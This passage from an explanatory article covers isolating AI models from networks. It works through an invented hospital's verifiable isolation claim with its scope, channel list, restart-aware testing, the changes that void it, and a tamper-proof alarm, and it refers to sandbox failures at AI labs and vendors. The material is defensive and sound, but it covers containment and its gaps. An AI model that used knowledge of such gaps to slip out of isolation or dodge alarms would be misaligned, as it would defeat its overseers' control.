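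Strengthening isolation also takes time. Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity tests and stopped higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks. In an earlier effort that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. As part of that effort, Anthropic made its own computers block outgoing traffic by default, but it overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents had happened. A company with less money, or a hospital with a small computing department, could not do this.

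### A claim that someone can check

Willison, a programmer who has tried many sandboxes, complains that their makers rarely document them thoroughly, so he can't tell how far to trust them. The claim "the model is isolated" also lacks detail, so someone who doubts it has nothing specific to test.

A better claim includes its scope, a list of every channel, who verified it and when, which changes would void it, and which alarm sounds if it fails. Here is how the hospital in Magdeburg might write one (the details are invented).

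| Part of the claim | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Nobody outside the hospital can obtain patient records through the model server. The claim doesn't cover wrong answers, or staff who copy answers elsewhere. |
| Channels | Staff browsers on the internal network, the backup system, temperature monitoring, the supplier's monthly query count, the update server, the technician's laptop and the USB ports. Each has an owner and a stated limit. The firewall blocks all other traffic. |
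| Verification | A named engineer who did not build the system tested every channel on March 3, including after restarts. The claim expires after six months. |
| What voids it | A new model, any new tool or source of documents, a change to the firewall, or a new supplier with access. |
| Alarm | The firewall reports any attempt to contact an unlisted address to the engineer on duty, who may disconnect the server without asking anyone. |

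The scope has to come first because the other parts depend on it. A doctor can email patient records out of the hospital regardless of the firewall, so a claim that covered this would be false from the start. If the claim explicitly excludes email, the hospital's privacy office will know that email needs some other protection.

Listing the channels is the step that has failed most often. Blocking everything by default reduces this problem. If all network traffic has to pass through one firewall that refuses anything not listed, a network channel that the engineer forgets to list stays closed. The engineer then has to show that no cable or wireless connection bypasses the firewall, which is easier than imagining every use of the network. The firewall doesn't stop people from carrying data by hand, or prevent a listed channel from doing more than its owner realizes. The supplier's query count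 should therefore have limits on its size and on how often it is sent.

A list of reachable services also doesn't specify what the model may do with them, which was the problem in the gym agent's case. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a particular resource and a condition. If Magdeburg connected its model to the appointment system, the entry should read "may move appointments for the requesting doctor's own patients", and the appointment system should enforce that limit.

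Verification should use the system as it runs. The engineer can try to send a harmless file from the server to an outside computer that the hospital controls, by every route on the list and several others. One attempt can miss a fault that comes and goes. Verizon's block on the Impala failed after roughly one restart in 10 or 12. At one in 12, a single check would have missed the fault about 92 percent of the time, and a tester would have needed 35 restarts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The claim should also name one person, because Anthropic and its testing partner each misunderstood what the other had arranged.

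The conditions that void the claim matter more for agents than for older software. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of a test. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Alabi thinks every change in what a long-running agent can do should prompt a reassessment of its tools and of whether the task should continue. The hospital's planned retrieval and agent services would each void the claim until somebody tested them.

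After a security fix to the server, the hospital could repeat just the quick connection test. If staff had to redo the whole assessment each time, they would start putting fixes off.

The alarm has to run somewhere the model can't alter it, and the hospital has to test it. Once a week, at a time the duty engineer doesn't know, a colleague could make the server contact an unlisted address. If nobody calls within a few minutes, the alarm doesn't work, and the claim is void until the alarm works.
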